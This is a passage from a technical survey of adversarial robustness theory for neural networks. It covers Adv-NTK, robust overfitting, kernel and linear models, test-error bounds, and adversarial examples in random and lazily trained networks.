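| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.00% | 10.04% | 20.21% |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.62% | 1.31% | 26.79% |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.00% | 3.50% | 13.13% |

Adv-NTK is far more robust than the plain kernel in every row. Its advantage over the finite networks is harder to interpret. The ten-layer baselines scored exactly 10.00% in all three runs, which is the accuracy a network gets by giving every image the same label, so they had failed to train. The comparison also uses the finite networks from the end of training, and Fu and Wang report that Adv-NTK did not beat the best network seen during training. On SVHN at 4/255, a three-layer finite convolutional network reached 57.07%,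 while Adv-NTK reached 22.83%. Fu and Wang suggest that the non-linearity of finite networks captures additional robustness.

Success with Adv-NTK would also be weak evidence for the theory of training behind it, because the algorithm doesn't restrict ϖ to values that adversarial training could produce. In the theory, every entry of Ξ(t) is at least t, and the ten outputs for one image share the same entry. Adv-NTK instead has 100,000 free numbers, one for each image and output, and they can be negative. The robustness comes from fitting these numbers to attacked validation images, which is itself a form of adversarial training.

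Much of the gain may come from early stopping. On CIFAR-10, Fu and Wang ran 50 steps of length 0.1, so ϖ moved a total distance of at most 5, and the root-mean-square change across its 100,000 entries was at most 0.016. The plain kernel, in contrast, corresponds to infinite training time. They did not compare their method with a kernel model that uses one common value for all entries of ϖ, which is ordinary training stopped early, with the stopping time chosen on the same attacked validation images. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether treating each image differently helps at all.

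Memory and computing time also limit the method. Fu and Wang left out global average pooling, which most large image networks use, because computing its kernel exactly takes too much of both. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) still lists adversarial training of infinitely wide networks as future work that could help guide the choice of architectures and training settings.

### How far real networks go back

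The three-layer network in the table gives a rough test of degeneration. If long adversarial training led back to the ordinary kernel model, the network's robust accuracy should approach 2.81%, but it was 26.93% after 20,000 steps. Rice and colleagues' networks also kept most of their robustness. These networks may not have trained for long enough, or may have been too narrow for the kernel approximation, but in either case the theory doesn't apply to the experiments it was meant to explain.

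Fu and Wang's model conflicts more seriously with what happens on the training images. During robust overfitting, the robust training loss falls, so the network becomes harder to attack on these images. A network that had returned to ordinary training would be easy to attack on them too. In the model, the attacked training loss also falls, but only because the attack fades. If we tested the final network with PGD at a fixed radius, its robust training loss would probably be high.

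The timing of robust overfitting is also unexplained. In a gradient-flow model, lowering the learning rate only slows training, so it should also slow degeneration. In Rice and colleagues' main experiment, however, the robust test error began to rise soon after they lowered the learning rate. Smoother schedules gave smoother curves but did not prevent the rise.

### Kernel regression that becomes too flat

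Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, reached a different end point while also working with kernels. They minimise the robust squared loss over all functions in an RKHS, with a penalty λ on the squared RKHS norm. For a small ℓ2 radius ρ, the objective is approximately

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(|y_i-f(x_i)|+\rho\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|\Big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2 .$$

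The sum has the same form as the fixed-radius loss in Fu and Wang's model, except that the input gradient now belongs to the function being fitted. Training can therefore reduce it, and the result depends on how λ compares with ρ²:

- If λ is much larger than ρ² but much smaller than ρ, the penalty outweighs the gradient term, and the solution is close to ordinary kernel regression.
- If λ is much smaller than ρ², the solution fits every label and has a gradient of nearly zero at every training point.
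- If λ is of the same order as ρ², the solution lies between these two.

(The list of cases after their first formula has two of these the wrong way round, but their later discussion is correct.)

A function that is flat at every training point has to change more steeply elsewhere, so flatness at those points doesn't guarantee robustness. Zhang and Li show this with two nearby points that have different labels, where the true function is a straight line between them. If the points are at −1 and +1 and have labels −1 and +1, the lowest-degree polynomial that fits both labels and is flat at both points is $\tfrac32t-\tfrac12t^3$. Its slope at the midpoint is 1.5, while the straight line has slope 1. Zhang and Li prove that too small a penalty gives a larger Lipschitz constant and a larger error on this segment than ordinary kernel regression, and that some penalty of order ρ² does better than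 ordinary regression on both measures.

In both theories, regularisation helps. Without it, the network becomes the ordinary solution in Fu and Wang's theory and a function that is too flat at the training points in Zhang and Li's. This difference comes partly from the order in which the theories take their limits. Stopping gradient descent at time t acts roughly like a penalty of size 1/t. The gradient term in the objective is of order ρ², so it takes a time of order 1/ρ² to have much effect. For ρ = 0.06, this is about 280 times as long as fitting a comparable pattern in the clean data. If a theory makes the attack negligible relative to the input before taking the training time to infinity, it describes only the earlier phase, in which adversarial training resembles ordinary training.

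Zhang and Li's simulations show the predicted rise in error. They drew 50 training points in three dimensions and ran gradient descent on the robust loss with a Gaussian kernel and no penalty. To simulate an attack, they picked the worst of a set of random perturbations. The clean test error fell from 0.238 after 10 iterations to 0.136 after 1,000, then rose to 0.151 after 30,000. The largest input gradient on the test points also fell, then rose to about a quarter above its lowest value.

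The evidence from images is weaker. On pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images and random noise instead of an attack, even the smallest penalty gave a lower error than ordinary kernel regression (0.162 against 0.215 for the digits 2 and 7). Zhang and Li suspect that numerical problems caused this difference. Their theorems also require a kernel whose feature vectors change smoothly with the input, which excludes the ReLU tangent kernel. Zhang and Li measure clean error, whereas robust overfitting is a rise in robust error.

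### Memorising the neighbourhood of each training point

Adversarially trained networks classify clean test images well, with over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their robust test accuracy is only about 50%. Neither kernel theory addresses this gap. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2023) ask what kind of function could show this gap and still be robust on the training set.

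The proposed function combines memorisation with an ordinary classifier that is accurate but fragile. Inside the ball of radius ρ around each training point $x_i$, it returns the label $y_i$. Everywhere else, it returns the ordinary classifier's answer. No attack within ρ succeeds on a training point, and the function classifies clean test images correctly, but attacks on new images work as well as they do against the ordinary classifier.

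Li and Li prove that, given a fragile classifier of moderate size and classes more than 2ρ apart, a ReLU network can represent this function, which memorises the balls, with only about Nd extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors. They also extend the result of *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that robustness on new data can require a network exponentially large in d. This worst-case bound may not apply to images, but it gives a reason why training might lead to memorisation.

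To find out whether training does so, they analyse a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data. Each input consists of several patches, exactly one of which carries a signal that indicates the label. They prove that adversarial training passes through three stages. The network learns only part of the true signal, then memorises the noise in individual training examples, which makes it robust on those examples. This is feature learning, so the result lies outside the kernel regime.

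Li and Li's account, unlike Fu and Wang's, agrees with the falling robust training loss, but it explains a gap between training and test robustness more directly than a decline in robust test accuracy over time. Fu and Wang object that it covers only shallow networks and does not show why a network loses robustness it already had. A network could memorise the training balls late in training without losing robust test accuracy. To explain the decline, the account would also have to show that memorising makes the function worse around new images, much as flattening does in Zhang and Li's two-point example.

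An experiment by Rice and colleagues fits memorisation better than degeneration. When they added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, severe robust overfitting no longer appeared, although the robust test error varied a lot from epoch to epoch. If the network overfits by memorising its training examples, more examples should help, since memorising them takes more capacity and the true signal becomes relatively easier to learn. In Fu and Wang's model, adversarial training still returns to ordinary training when there is more data. The extra data can only delay this, because adding examples can lower the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix but never raise it.

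## Robust test error, early stopping and interpolation

The convergence theorems cover only the training images, and robust overfitting shows that a low robust loss on those images does not ensure robustness on new ones. Theorists have looked for separate guarantees about new data, both for adversarially trained models and for models trained ordinarily and attacked only at test time. In both cases, the guarantees mostly apply to training that stops early.

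### Approaching the best possible robust test loss

*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) proves that adversarial training can bring the robust test loss of a two-layer ReLU network arbitrarily close to the lowest that any function could reach. This lowest loss may be far above zero, because the labels may be noisy and the perturbation sets of examples with different labels may overlap. The proof assumes an attacker that finds the worst allowed perturbation of every training example at every step, which PGD cannot guarantee.

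The network is

$$f(x;W)=\frac{c}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where training changes only the $w_j$, and c is an output scale that the trainer chooses. Inputs have length at most 1, and the loss is logistic. Gradient descent with step size α runs for at most T steps, but stops sooner if the weights get further than 2R from their initial values. The trainer then keeps the weights with the lowest robust training loss up to that point.

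Let Z be any comparison network within R of the initial weights, where R is at least 1 and at least αc. If αc² ≤ 1, the robust test loss of the trained network satisfies, with high probability,

$$L_{\text{test}}(W)\le\frac{2}{2-\alpha c^2}\,L^{\text{lin}}_{\text{test}}(Z)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\alpha T}+\frac{cR\,(d+\sqrt{\rho m})}{\sqrt N}+\frac{cR^{4/3}d^{1/3}}{m^{1/6}}\right),$$

where $L^{\text{lin}}_{\text{test}}(Z)$ is the robust test loss of Z in the linearised network. The proof bounds the trained network's test loss by its training loss, compares that with the training loss of Z, and then returns from Z's training loss to its test loss. In the bracket, the first term comes from stopping after finitely many steps, the second from having finitely many examples, and the third from the difference between the network and its linearisation. To reach the best possible loss, Li and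 Telgarsky choose a Z that approximates a nearly optimal continuous function.

Two of these terms depend on the width m. A wider network is closer to linear, which reduces one term, but the attack adds another of order $\sqrt{\rho m/N}$, so m must grow more slowly than N. Without an attack, the function class is linear in the weights, and the standard bound depends on how far the weights are from initialisation, not on how many there are. The worst output over a perturbation set is not linear in the weights, so Li and Telgarsky cover the set of possible weights with a fine grid, which needs more points when there are more weights.

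Together, the two width conditions make the bound very demanding. For a gap of $\varepsilon$, with the dimension treated as a constant, the width $m$ must be of order $R_0^8/\varepsilon^8$ and the number of examples must be of order $\max(1, \rho m)\,R_0^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $R_0=cR$ measures the complexity of the comparison function. For $R_0=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\rho=0.06$, about $6\times10^{18}$ examples are needed. Without an attack, $\rho=0$ and about 10,000 are enough.

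Li and Telgarsky also give a schedule that reaches the best possible loss in the limit of infinite data. For N training examples, it sets the width to $\sqrt N$, which is only about 224 when N is 50,000, and the number of steps to N. For a fixed comparison function, the linearisation term falls as $N^{-1/36}$, so halving it takes about 7 × 10¹⁰ times as much data. The theorem shows that adversarial training can work in principle, but this term shrinks too slowly for the limit to be approached in practice.

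A low robust loss also does not by itself guarantee a low robust error rate. Suppose the inputs are −1 and +1, their labels are random, and the attacker can turn either input into the other. A constant prediction is wrong half the time. A function that returns 0.001 at +1 and −0.001 at −1 has almost the same loss, but the attacker can always make its sign wrong. Moving the decision threshold slightly away from zero fixes this. Li and Telgarsky prove that, with the best threshold and the logistic loss, the excess error rate is at most about 1.22 times the square root of the excess loss.

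Early stopping keeps the weights in the region where the proof works, but the rule assumes the trainer knows R. Li and Telgarsky suggest using validation data to choose the stopping point in practice. They expect training to stop well before robust overfitting begins, so the theorem doesn't explain the later rise in test error.

### Stability without the kernel regime

Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, also analyse the test loss of adversarially trained networks, but with a different method. They ask how much the final weights would change if one training example were different. If the weights would hardly change, the network cannot depend much on any single example, so its loss on new examples must be close to its training loss.

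For a smooth convex loss, two runs of gradient descent on datasets that differ in one example drift apart by order α/N per step. The robust loss of a wide two-layer network is nearly convex, for the reason given in the convergence proof, but it is not smooth. Its gradient jumps when the attack switches from one worst point to another. If each attack comes within τ of the highest possible loss, the distance between the two runs after T steps is of order

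$$\alpha\sqrt T+\frac{\alpha T}{N}+\sqrt{\tau\alpha T},$$

as long as the width is at least of order (αT)². The first term comes from the jumps and the last from the imperfect attack. No term grows with the width. The upper limit on width in Li and Telgarsky's theorem may therefore come from their method of proof, at least for the smooth activation functions that Zhang, Wang and Arora require.

Write s for a constant multiple of the sum above. For inputs of length at most 1 and a comparison network W* at distance R from the initial weights, their bound is

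$$\min_{t\le T}\ \mathbb E\,L_{\text{test}}(W_t)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-s}\left[L_{\text{test}}(W^*)+\frac{2R^2}{\alpha T}+\frac{\alpha}{2}+\tau\right].$$

With step sizes of order $1/\sqrt T$, the bound multiplies the comparison loss by a fixed factor of 1.1. This has little effect if a nearby network has almost no robust loss. If the best robust loss is 0.5, however, the bound levels off at 0.55, and only smaller steps can bring it closer to 0.5.

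They also cover training that uses each example only once. The factor 1/(1 − s) then disappears, because every example is new when the network trains on it. The attack can also be much weaker, since τ only has to be of order ε, whereas repeated passes with a gap of ε need τ to be of order ε³/R², or 10⁻⁵ in the example below.

The table compares the bounds for R = 10 and ε = 0.1, with ρ = 0.06 in the bounds that depend on it. It leaves out constants and logarithms. For Li and Telgarsky, R stands for $R_0$.

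| | Li and Telgarsky | Zhang, Wang and Arora, repeated passes | Zhang, Wang and Arora, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | smooth | smooth |
| Width | R⁸/ε⁸ = 10¹⁶ | R⁴/ε² = 10⁶ | R⁴/ε² = 10⁶ |
| Examples | ρR¹⁰/ε¹⁰ = 6 × 10¹⁸ | R²/ε² = 10⁴ | R²/ε² = 10⁴ |
| Steps | R²/ε² = 10⁴ | R⁴/ε⁴ = 10⁸ | R²/ε² = 10⁴ |

The stability bounds hold for any data distribution, any perturbation set and any initial hidden weights, including those of a pre-trained network. They also hold when the weights move a total distance of order $\sqrt m$, or about 1 per neuron. This is enough to change the tangent kernel, so in this sense the bounds apply beyond the kernel regime.

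They still depend on whether a robust network exists near the starting point. With random initial weights, R is the same distance that appears in the existence theorems, and it is mostly unknown. The analysis covers only two-layer networks. It bounds the lowest expected test loss over all steps but does not identify which step achieves it, so someone using the method would have to find that step with held-out data.

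Zhang, Wang and Arora also study a smoothed version of the robust loss, which removes the $\alpha\sqrt T$ term. But each training step then requires solving a separate min-max problem, which takes considerably more computation.

### The best possible rate, and ordinary training that reaches it

For ordinary training in the kernel regime, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* works out how small the robust test error can be. The problem is regression. Inputs X lie in the d-dimensional unit cube with a density bounded above and away from zero, and labels are $f^*(X)$ plus noise. An attacker moves the test input by up to ρ in the ℓ2 norm, and the adversarial risk of an estimate $\hat f$ is

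$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le\rho}\big|\hat f(x')-f^*(X)\big|^2\Big].$$

The true function belongs to a Sobolev space of smoothness s. For a whole number s, this means that its derivatives up to order s have finite mean square, and the definition extends to fractions. The minimax risk is the worst-case risk, over all such functions of bounded norm, of the best possible estimator. Up to constants that depend on s, d and the noise, it equals

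$$\rho^{2\min(1,s)}+N^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

The second term is the usual error from learning from N noisy examples. It falls faster for smoother functions and more slowly in higher dimensions. The first term would remain even with unlimited data. The attacker can move the input by ρ, which changes a function with a bounded slope by order ρ and the squared error by order ρ². Smoothness beyond s = 1 doesn't help with this term, because the function can still have a slope. A rougher function, with s below 1, can change by as much as $\rho^s$.

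The next table gives the second term for N = 50,000 and the radius at which the two terms are equal, ignoring constants. The larger value of s for each dimension, (d + 1)/2, is the smoothness of functions in the RKHS of the ReLU tangent kernel.

| d | s | Error from limited data | Radius at which the terms are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.165 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.0035 | 0.059 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
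| 3,072 | 1,536.5 | 0.0045 | 0.067 |

In the dimension of CIFAR-10, 50,000 examples are almost useless for learning a function with only one derivative, whatever the attacker does. The kernel's own functions are easy to learn because they have more than 1,500 derivatives. These figures illustrate the formula but do not predict errors on images, since its constants may change greatly with d. The usual CIFAR-10 budget also has an ℓ2 length of 1.74 on this scale, which exceeds the maximum radius of 1 assumed in the proof of the lower bound.

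A wide ReLU network reaches the best rate by ordinary gradient flow, if s is greater than d/2 and training stops at time

$$t^*=N^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}.$$

To see why, we can split the adversarial risk into two parts:

$$\text{adversarial risk}\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb E\big|\hat f(X)-f^*(X)\big|^2+2\,\mathbb E\sup_{\|x'-X\|\le\rho}\big|\hat f(x')-\hat f(X)\big|^2 .$$

The first part is the ordinary error, for which earlier work had shown that early stopping is optimal. The second measures how much the learned function changes near a typical input. Stopping at $t^*$ keeps the function's Sobolev norm bounded on average, which limits this change to order $\rho^2$ when $d \ge 2$. The stopping time depends on the smoothness but not on the radius, so the same network is optimal, up to constants, for every radius.

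This needs the true function to be bounded, as it is for s > d/2. For s ≤ d/2, the paper shows that no estimator chosen without knowing the radius can reach the rate at every radius. The theorem also assumes that the true function is smooth enough to be robust itself, and that training stops long before the network fits the noise, so it does not mean that ordinary training can replace adversarial training on images.

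### What happens when ordinary training fits the noise

If ordinary training continues for ever, the network becomes the minimum-norm interpolant, the function with the smallest RKHS norm that fits every label exactly. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* proves that, with Gaussian label noise, a bounded true function and large enough N, its adversarial risk is at least of order

$$\log(N\rho^d),$$

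provided that $N\rho^d$ grows without limit. This quantity is roughly the number of training inputs that an attacker can reach from a test input. The interpolant repeats each of their noisy labels exactly, so the attacker can move to the one with the largest error. Among k Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the largest is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$, and squaring it gives the logarithm. More data makes things worse, because it gives the attacker more errors to choose from.

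This argument uses only the fact that the function fits the labels, so changing the kernel or the interpolant would not help. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, also ask whether any interpolating method can be robust. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, they show that interpolation inherently harms robustness for another class of smooth functions.

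Interpolation can be harmless for ordinary error, a phenomenon called benign overfitting. For example, adding a very narrow, spiky kernel to the tangent kernel gives a function that fits the noise with thin spikes. Its ordinary error still goes to zero because a random test input rarely lands on a spike, but its adversarial risk grows because an attacker can look for the spikes. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The surprising harmfulness of benign overfitting for adversarial robustness*, had earlier shown that adversarial risk can diverge in this way. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* points out that their assumptions about the true function effectively reduce the tangent kernel to a linear model.

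The harm begins after a finite time. The lower bound applies once t exceeds $N^{1+6/d}$, because the network has by then fitted almost all the noise. The proof shows that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is proportional to the distance between the two closest training inputs, so this pair determines how long a complete fit takes. If the true function lies in the kernel's own space, then for d = 5 and N = 400 the optimal stopping time is about 26 and the lower bound applies from about 530,000. These times ignore constants, but neither theorem covers the long period between them.

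In the paper's experiments, the adversarial risk fell and then rose on one-dimensional data, five-dimensional data and a medical dataset with ten variables. The late rise was drastic in one dimension, but in the other two cases the risk levelled off at a high value. A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten points, developed visible spikes at the noisy labels. Averaging the trained model's outputs over randomly perturbed inputs kept the risk stable in one dimension but worked poorly on the other data.

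The theorem concerns ordinary training, but in Fu and Wang's linearised model long adversarial training converges to the same function if the initial output is zero, so the lower bound would apply to adversarial training too. The bound is unlikely to explain why image classifiers are fragile, because an attack on a CIFAR-10 image usually cannot reach any training image and so cannot exploit a mislabelled one.

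### Interpolation can hurt without noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, remove the noise. Their regression result is again about ordinary training. The true function is linear, $y=\theta^*\cdot x$ with $\theta^*$ of length 1, and the inputs are Gaussian and have more coordinates than there are training examples. The attacker may only move an input perpendicular to $\theta^*$, so this never changes the correct answer.

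Split the learned vector $\hat\theta$ into a part along $\theta^*$ and a part perpendicular to it. Let A be the squared error of the part along $\theta^*$, and B the squared length of the perpendicular part. The ordinary error is A + B, and the robust error is

$$A+(1+\rho^2)\,B+\rho\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}\,B\,(A+B)} .$$

Only the perpendicular part responds to the attack, so robust error penalises B more heavily than ordinary error does. When N < d, the minimum-norm interpolant always has a perpendicular part. This interpolant is the projection of $\theta^*$ onto the span of the training inputs. For d = 4N, it is about half as long as $\theta^*$ and points about 60 degrees away from it.

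Ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the mean squared error, shrinks the perpendicular part faster than it damages the other part. The formulas of Donhauser and colleagues give the following values for d = 4N and ρ = 0.4.

| | Interpolant, λ → 0 | Ridge, λ = 4 | Always predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, error along the true direction | 0.563 | 0.779 | 1 |
| B, perpendicular part | 0.188 | 0.045 | 0 |
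| Ordinary error | 0.750 | 0.825 | 1 |
| Robust error | 1.019 | 0.955 | 1 |

The interpolant has the lowest ordinary error of the three but the highest robust error, slightly higher than that of a model that ignores the input. Early stopping acts much like such a penalty, so it also helps here, even though there is no noise. The best penalty increases with the ratio of coordinates to examples.

### Adversarially trained linear models

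Donhauser and colleagues did not use adversarial training for regression, because its usual form already prevents interpolation. A linear function must be constant to return exactly the same label throughout a ball around each training input. Classification requires only the correct sign, so an adversarially trained linear classifier can still fit its whole training set under attack.

For that case they analysed logistic regression trained with ℓ∞ attacks. Without a penalty, training converges in direction to the classifier with the largest robust margin on the training set. They show that a classifier with a positive ridge penalty has lower robust error on new data, again without label noise. In simulations with 1,000 examples, eight times as many coordinates and ρ = 0.1, both the penalty and early stopping lowered the robust error and the ordinary error. Robust overfitting therefore occurs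 in a model with no hidden layer, so feature learning cannot be its only cause.

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, study how the number of parameters affects an adversarially trained random-features model. They train only the output weights of a two-layer network with a shifted ReLU, using Gaussian inputs and a linear true function. They derive the exact robust test error in the limit where the number of features m, the number of examples N and the dimension d grow in fixed proportion. This error can be computed by solving an optimisation problem in five variables.

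The attack becomes simple in this limit because an input perturbation switches few of the neurons. The worst-case error on an example is then approximately

$$|y-f(x)|+\rho\,\|J\theta\|,$$

where θ holds the output weights and J is a fixed matrix. The second term measures the typical slope of the function and is the same for nearly every example. Adversarial training therefore penalises steep functions, as it does in Zhang and Li's kernel regression.

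With almost no attack, the test error is lowest for infinitely many features, but under an attack, adding features can increase the robust error. For N = 3d, no noise and a radius of up to 0.5, the robust error reaches its minimum at a finite number of features above N and then rises. With much more data per coordinate and ρ = 0.1, the best model can have fewer features than examples, so it cannot fit the training set exactly. Simulations with d = 100 and N = 300 matched the predictions closely.

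At a radius of 1 or more, the adversarially trained model did worse at every size than a model that always predicts zero. Overparameterisation may not be the only cause, because the attack is also very strong. Unlike the attack of Donhauser and colleagues, it can move inputs along the true direction. With ρ = 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, even the true function has a robust error of about 2.63, compared with 1.5 for always predicting zero.

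The setting also has a linear true function, which a small model can already represent, so the main advantage of large models does not appear. Li and Telgarsky make this point when they compare such results with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which wider networks were more robust. On images, a robust classifier may be too complicated for small networks to represent. Hassani and Javanmard also minimise the robust loss completely, whereas the stability bound restricts the number of steps but sets no upper limit on width.

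### Overfitted networks that stay robust

Some networks can fit every training label under attack and still be robust on new data. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove this for deep ReLU classifiers by constructing weights that minimise the adversarial training loss. They require the attack radius ρ, measured in the ℓ∞ norm, to be less than a sixth of the smallest distance between any two training inputs. The classes must be at least 2ρ apart, and the probability of each label must vary smoothly with the input and stay away from one half.

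Under these conditions, infinitely many minimisers have an excess robust error of at most about

$$3\,C\,N\,(4\rho)^d,$$

where C is the highest density of the inputs relative to a uniform distribution on the unit cube. To fit a wrong label under attack, the network must return it throughout a cube of side 2ρ around that training input. An attacker can push a test input into this cube from anywhere within 2ρ of the training input, which is a cube of side 4ρ. N such cubes have a total volume of at most $N(4\rho)^d$. Without an attack at test time, only the smaller cubes matter, which explains why robust error can exceed ordinary error even for these well-chosen networks.

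This is consistent with the lower bound for interpolants because the two results cover different radii. The lower bound requires $N\rho^d$ to grow without limit, so that each attack can reach many training inputs. The condition of Shi and colleagues makes $N\rho^d$ smaller than $3^{-d}$, so an attack usually can't reach any.

Image attacks are closer to the second case. Shi and colleagues put the smallest ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes at about 0.21. A sixth of that is 0.035, just above the usual attack radius of 0.031, but near-duplicates within a class could still violate the condition. With C = 1, the error bound would be about 10⁻²⁷⁶⁴, while adversarially trained networks misclassify about half of the attacked test images. Images occupy a tiny part of the cube, so C must be enormous for them and the bound tells us little about their error.

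The network's size depends on how smooth the label probabilities are. If they have α derivatives and stay at least ζ away from one half, the construction needs about $\zeta^{-d/\alpha}+N$ parameters, up to a logarithm. For ζ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the first term is 10³⁰⁷² if α = 1 but only 10 if α = 3,072. As with the minimax rate, a large d is manageable only if α is comparable to d.

The theorem also doesn't show that training would find these networks. Their construction uses the true label probabilities, which a trainer doesn't know, and the same training loss has other minimisers that may be far less robust. Robust overfitting suggests that PGD training tends towards these less robust minimisers.

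## Why networks that stay near initialisation can remain vulnerable

The existence theorems show that there is a robust network near the starting weights, and the convergence proofs show that adversarial training does about as well as that network. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) seems to prove the opposite, that an attacker can use one short step to fool every network in a small ball around the starting weights on almost any input. Its argument starts from untrained networks.

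### Adversarial examples in random networks

Take the two-layer ReLU network of Du and colleagues at initialisation and an input x of length 1. Each $w_j\cdot x$ is then a standard Gaussian variable g, and the random signs $a_j$ make the cross terms between neurons average to zero. This gives

$$\mathbb E f(x)^2=\mathbb E\,\sigma(g)^2=\frac12,\qquad \mathbb E\|\nabla_xf(x)\|^2=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\|w_j\|^2\big]=\frac d2 .$$

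The output is about 0.7 in size in any dimension, while the input gradient has a length of about $\sqrt{d/2}$. If the output is roughly linear over a short step, the shortest step that changes its sign has length

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla_xf(x)\|}\approx\frac{\sqrt{1/2}}{\sqrt{d/2}}=\frac1{\sqrt d}.$$

The network's width cancels out of the calculation. For CIFAR-10, $1/\sqrt d$ is 0.018, less than a third of the usual attack budget of about 0.06. Since the output is approximately Gaussian, a step of 0.06 would flip the output's sign for about 99.9% of inputs. Random noise is much less effective because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Noise would need a norm about as large as the input's to have a similar effect.

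*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that the output is close to linear over this distance. With a smooth activation function, a step of length s in any direction changes the input gradient by a fraction of order s, up to logarithmic factors. One gradient step of order $1/\sqrt d$ therefore flips the sign with high probability, at any width up to almost exponential in d. For the ReLU, whose gradient jumps when a neuron switches, the proof needs a width between about $d(\log d)^2$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$. Widths exponential in d and the infinite-width limit are still open. In the ReLU case, a step along $\sum_j a_jw_j$ can also flip the sign. That direction is the same for every x, so a single perturbation, with the appropriate sign, fools the network on most inputs.

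Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, had earlier studied deep networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. A random matrix that reduces the dimension this much still reaches every output direction without the columns for inactive neurons, so the input gradient cannot vanish through the layers. For an input of length $\sqrt d$, they showed that the gradient's norm stays above a constant within a distance of order $\sqrt{\log d}$, while the output is no larger than about $\sqrt{\log d}$. Following the gradient over that distance must therefore change the output's sign.

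Experiments also tested the attack on trained networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. The networks had 2 to 8 layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and classified MNIST digits as even or odd. With each image scaled to a Euclidean norm of 28, most of the 1,000 test images had an adversarial example a few units away.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to deeper networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) extended it to other activation functions. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that convolutional networks behave the same way. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026)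 examine this conjecture.

### From random networks to trained ones

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues let each neuron move by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$ from its starting weights, where $C_0$ is a constant independent of the width and the dimension. The output can then change by at most $C_0$, because each of the $m$ neurons contributes at most $C_0/\sqrt m$ times the prefactor $1/\sqrt m$.

The input gradient changes in two ways. The movement of the weights shifts it by at most $C_0$. Some neurons also switch on or off, but only about $\sqrt m$ of the m neurons start close enough to zero to do so, and their effect is of order $\sqrt d\,m^{-1/4}$. For large d and m, the gradient therefore keeps a length of at least $\sqrt d/4$. Leaving out the smaller terms, a single gradient step flips the sign if its length is slightly more than

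$$\frac{|f_0(x)|+C_0}{\sqrt{d/2}-C_0},$$

which is of order $1/\sqrt d$ when $C_0$ is fixed.

For a given input, the result holds with high probability for all networks in the ball at once, so adversarial training, like any other training algorithm, cannot help unless it moves the weights out of the ball. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues conclude that, for any distribution of unit-length inputs, the robust error is at least 0.9 at a perturbation radius of order $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. The result also covers some networks far from initialisation, because multiplying all the hidden weights of a ReLU network by a positive number doesn't change the sign of its output. Every rescaled copy of a network in the ball is therefore equally vulnerable.

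The theorem requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$. For CIFAR-10, the lower limit is about 2.3 × 10⁸ and the upper limit, with the constant set to 1, is about 960, so no width qualifies. With the same constant, the two limits cross only when $d$ reaches about three million, the number of colour values in a one-megapixel photograph, so the theorem is best read as a statement about very high dimensions.

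The formula's guarantee also weakens quickly as $C_0$ grows. For CIFAR-10 and a typical initial output of 0.7, the formula gives a step of 0.045 at $C_0=1$ but 0.37 at $C_0=10$. At $C_0\approx39$ the denominator reaches zero and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Lazy networks on MNIST

To test the predicted scale, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues trained two-layer networks with widths of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 to separate images of the digits 0 and 1, resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. They stopped training if any neuron moved further than $C_0/\sqrt m$, with $C_0$ between 10 and 40. All the networks had less than 1% test error. The step needed to flip a label, relative to the length of the image, shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt d$, as predicted, and was longer for larger $C_0$.

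The proof can't explain this agreement. For 784 pixels and $C_0=10$, the formula above gives a step longer than the image, so it doesn't imply that these particular networks are fragile.

A second experiment used adversarial training with PGD and, after each update, moved any neuron that had left the ball back to its edge. At a width of 1,000 and $C_0=10$, the networks resisted perturbations up to about $5/\sqrt d$, or 0.18 for full-size images of length 1. Slightly larger perturbations reduced robust accuracy to zero. With the perturbation fixed at 0.2, robust accuracy was near zero when neurons could move less than about $25/\sqrt m$, but the networks became completely robust when neurons could move slightly further.

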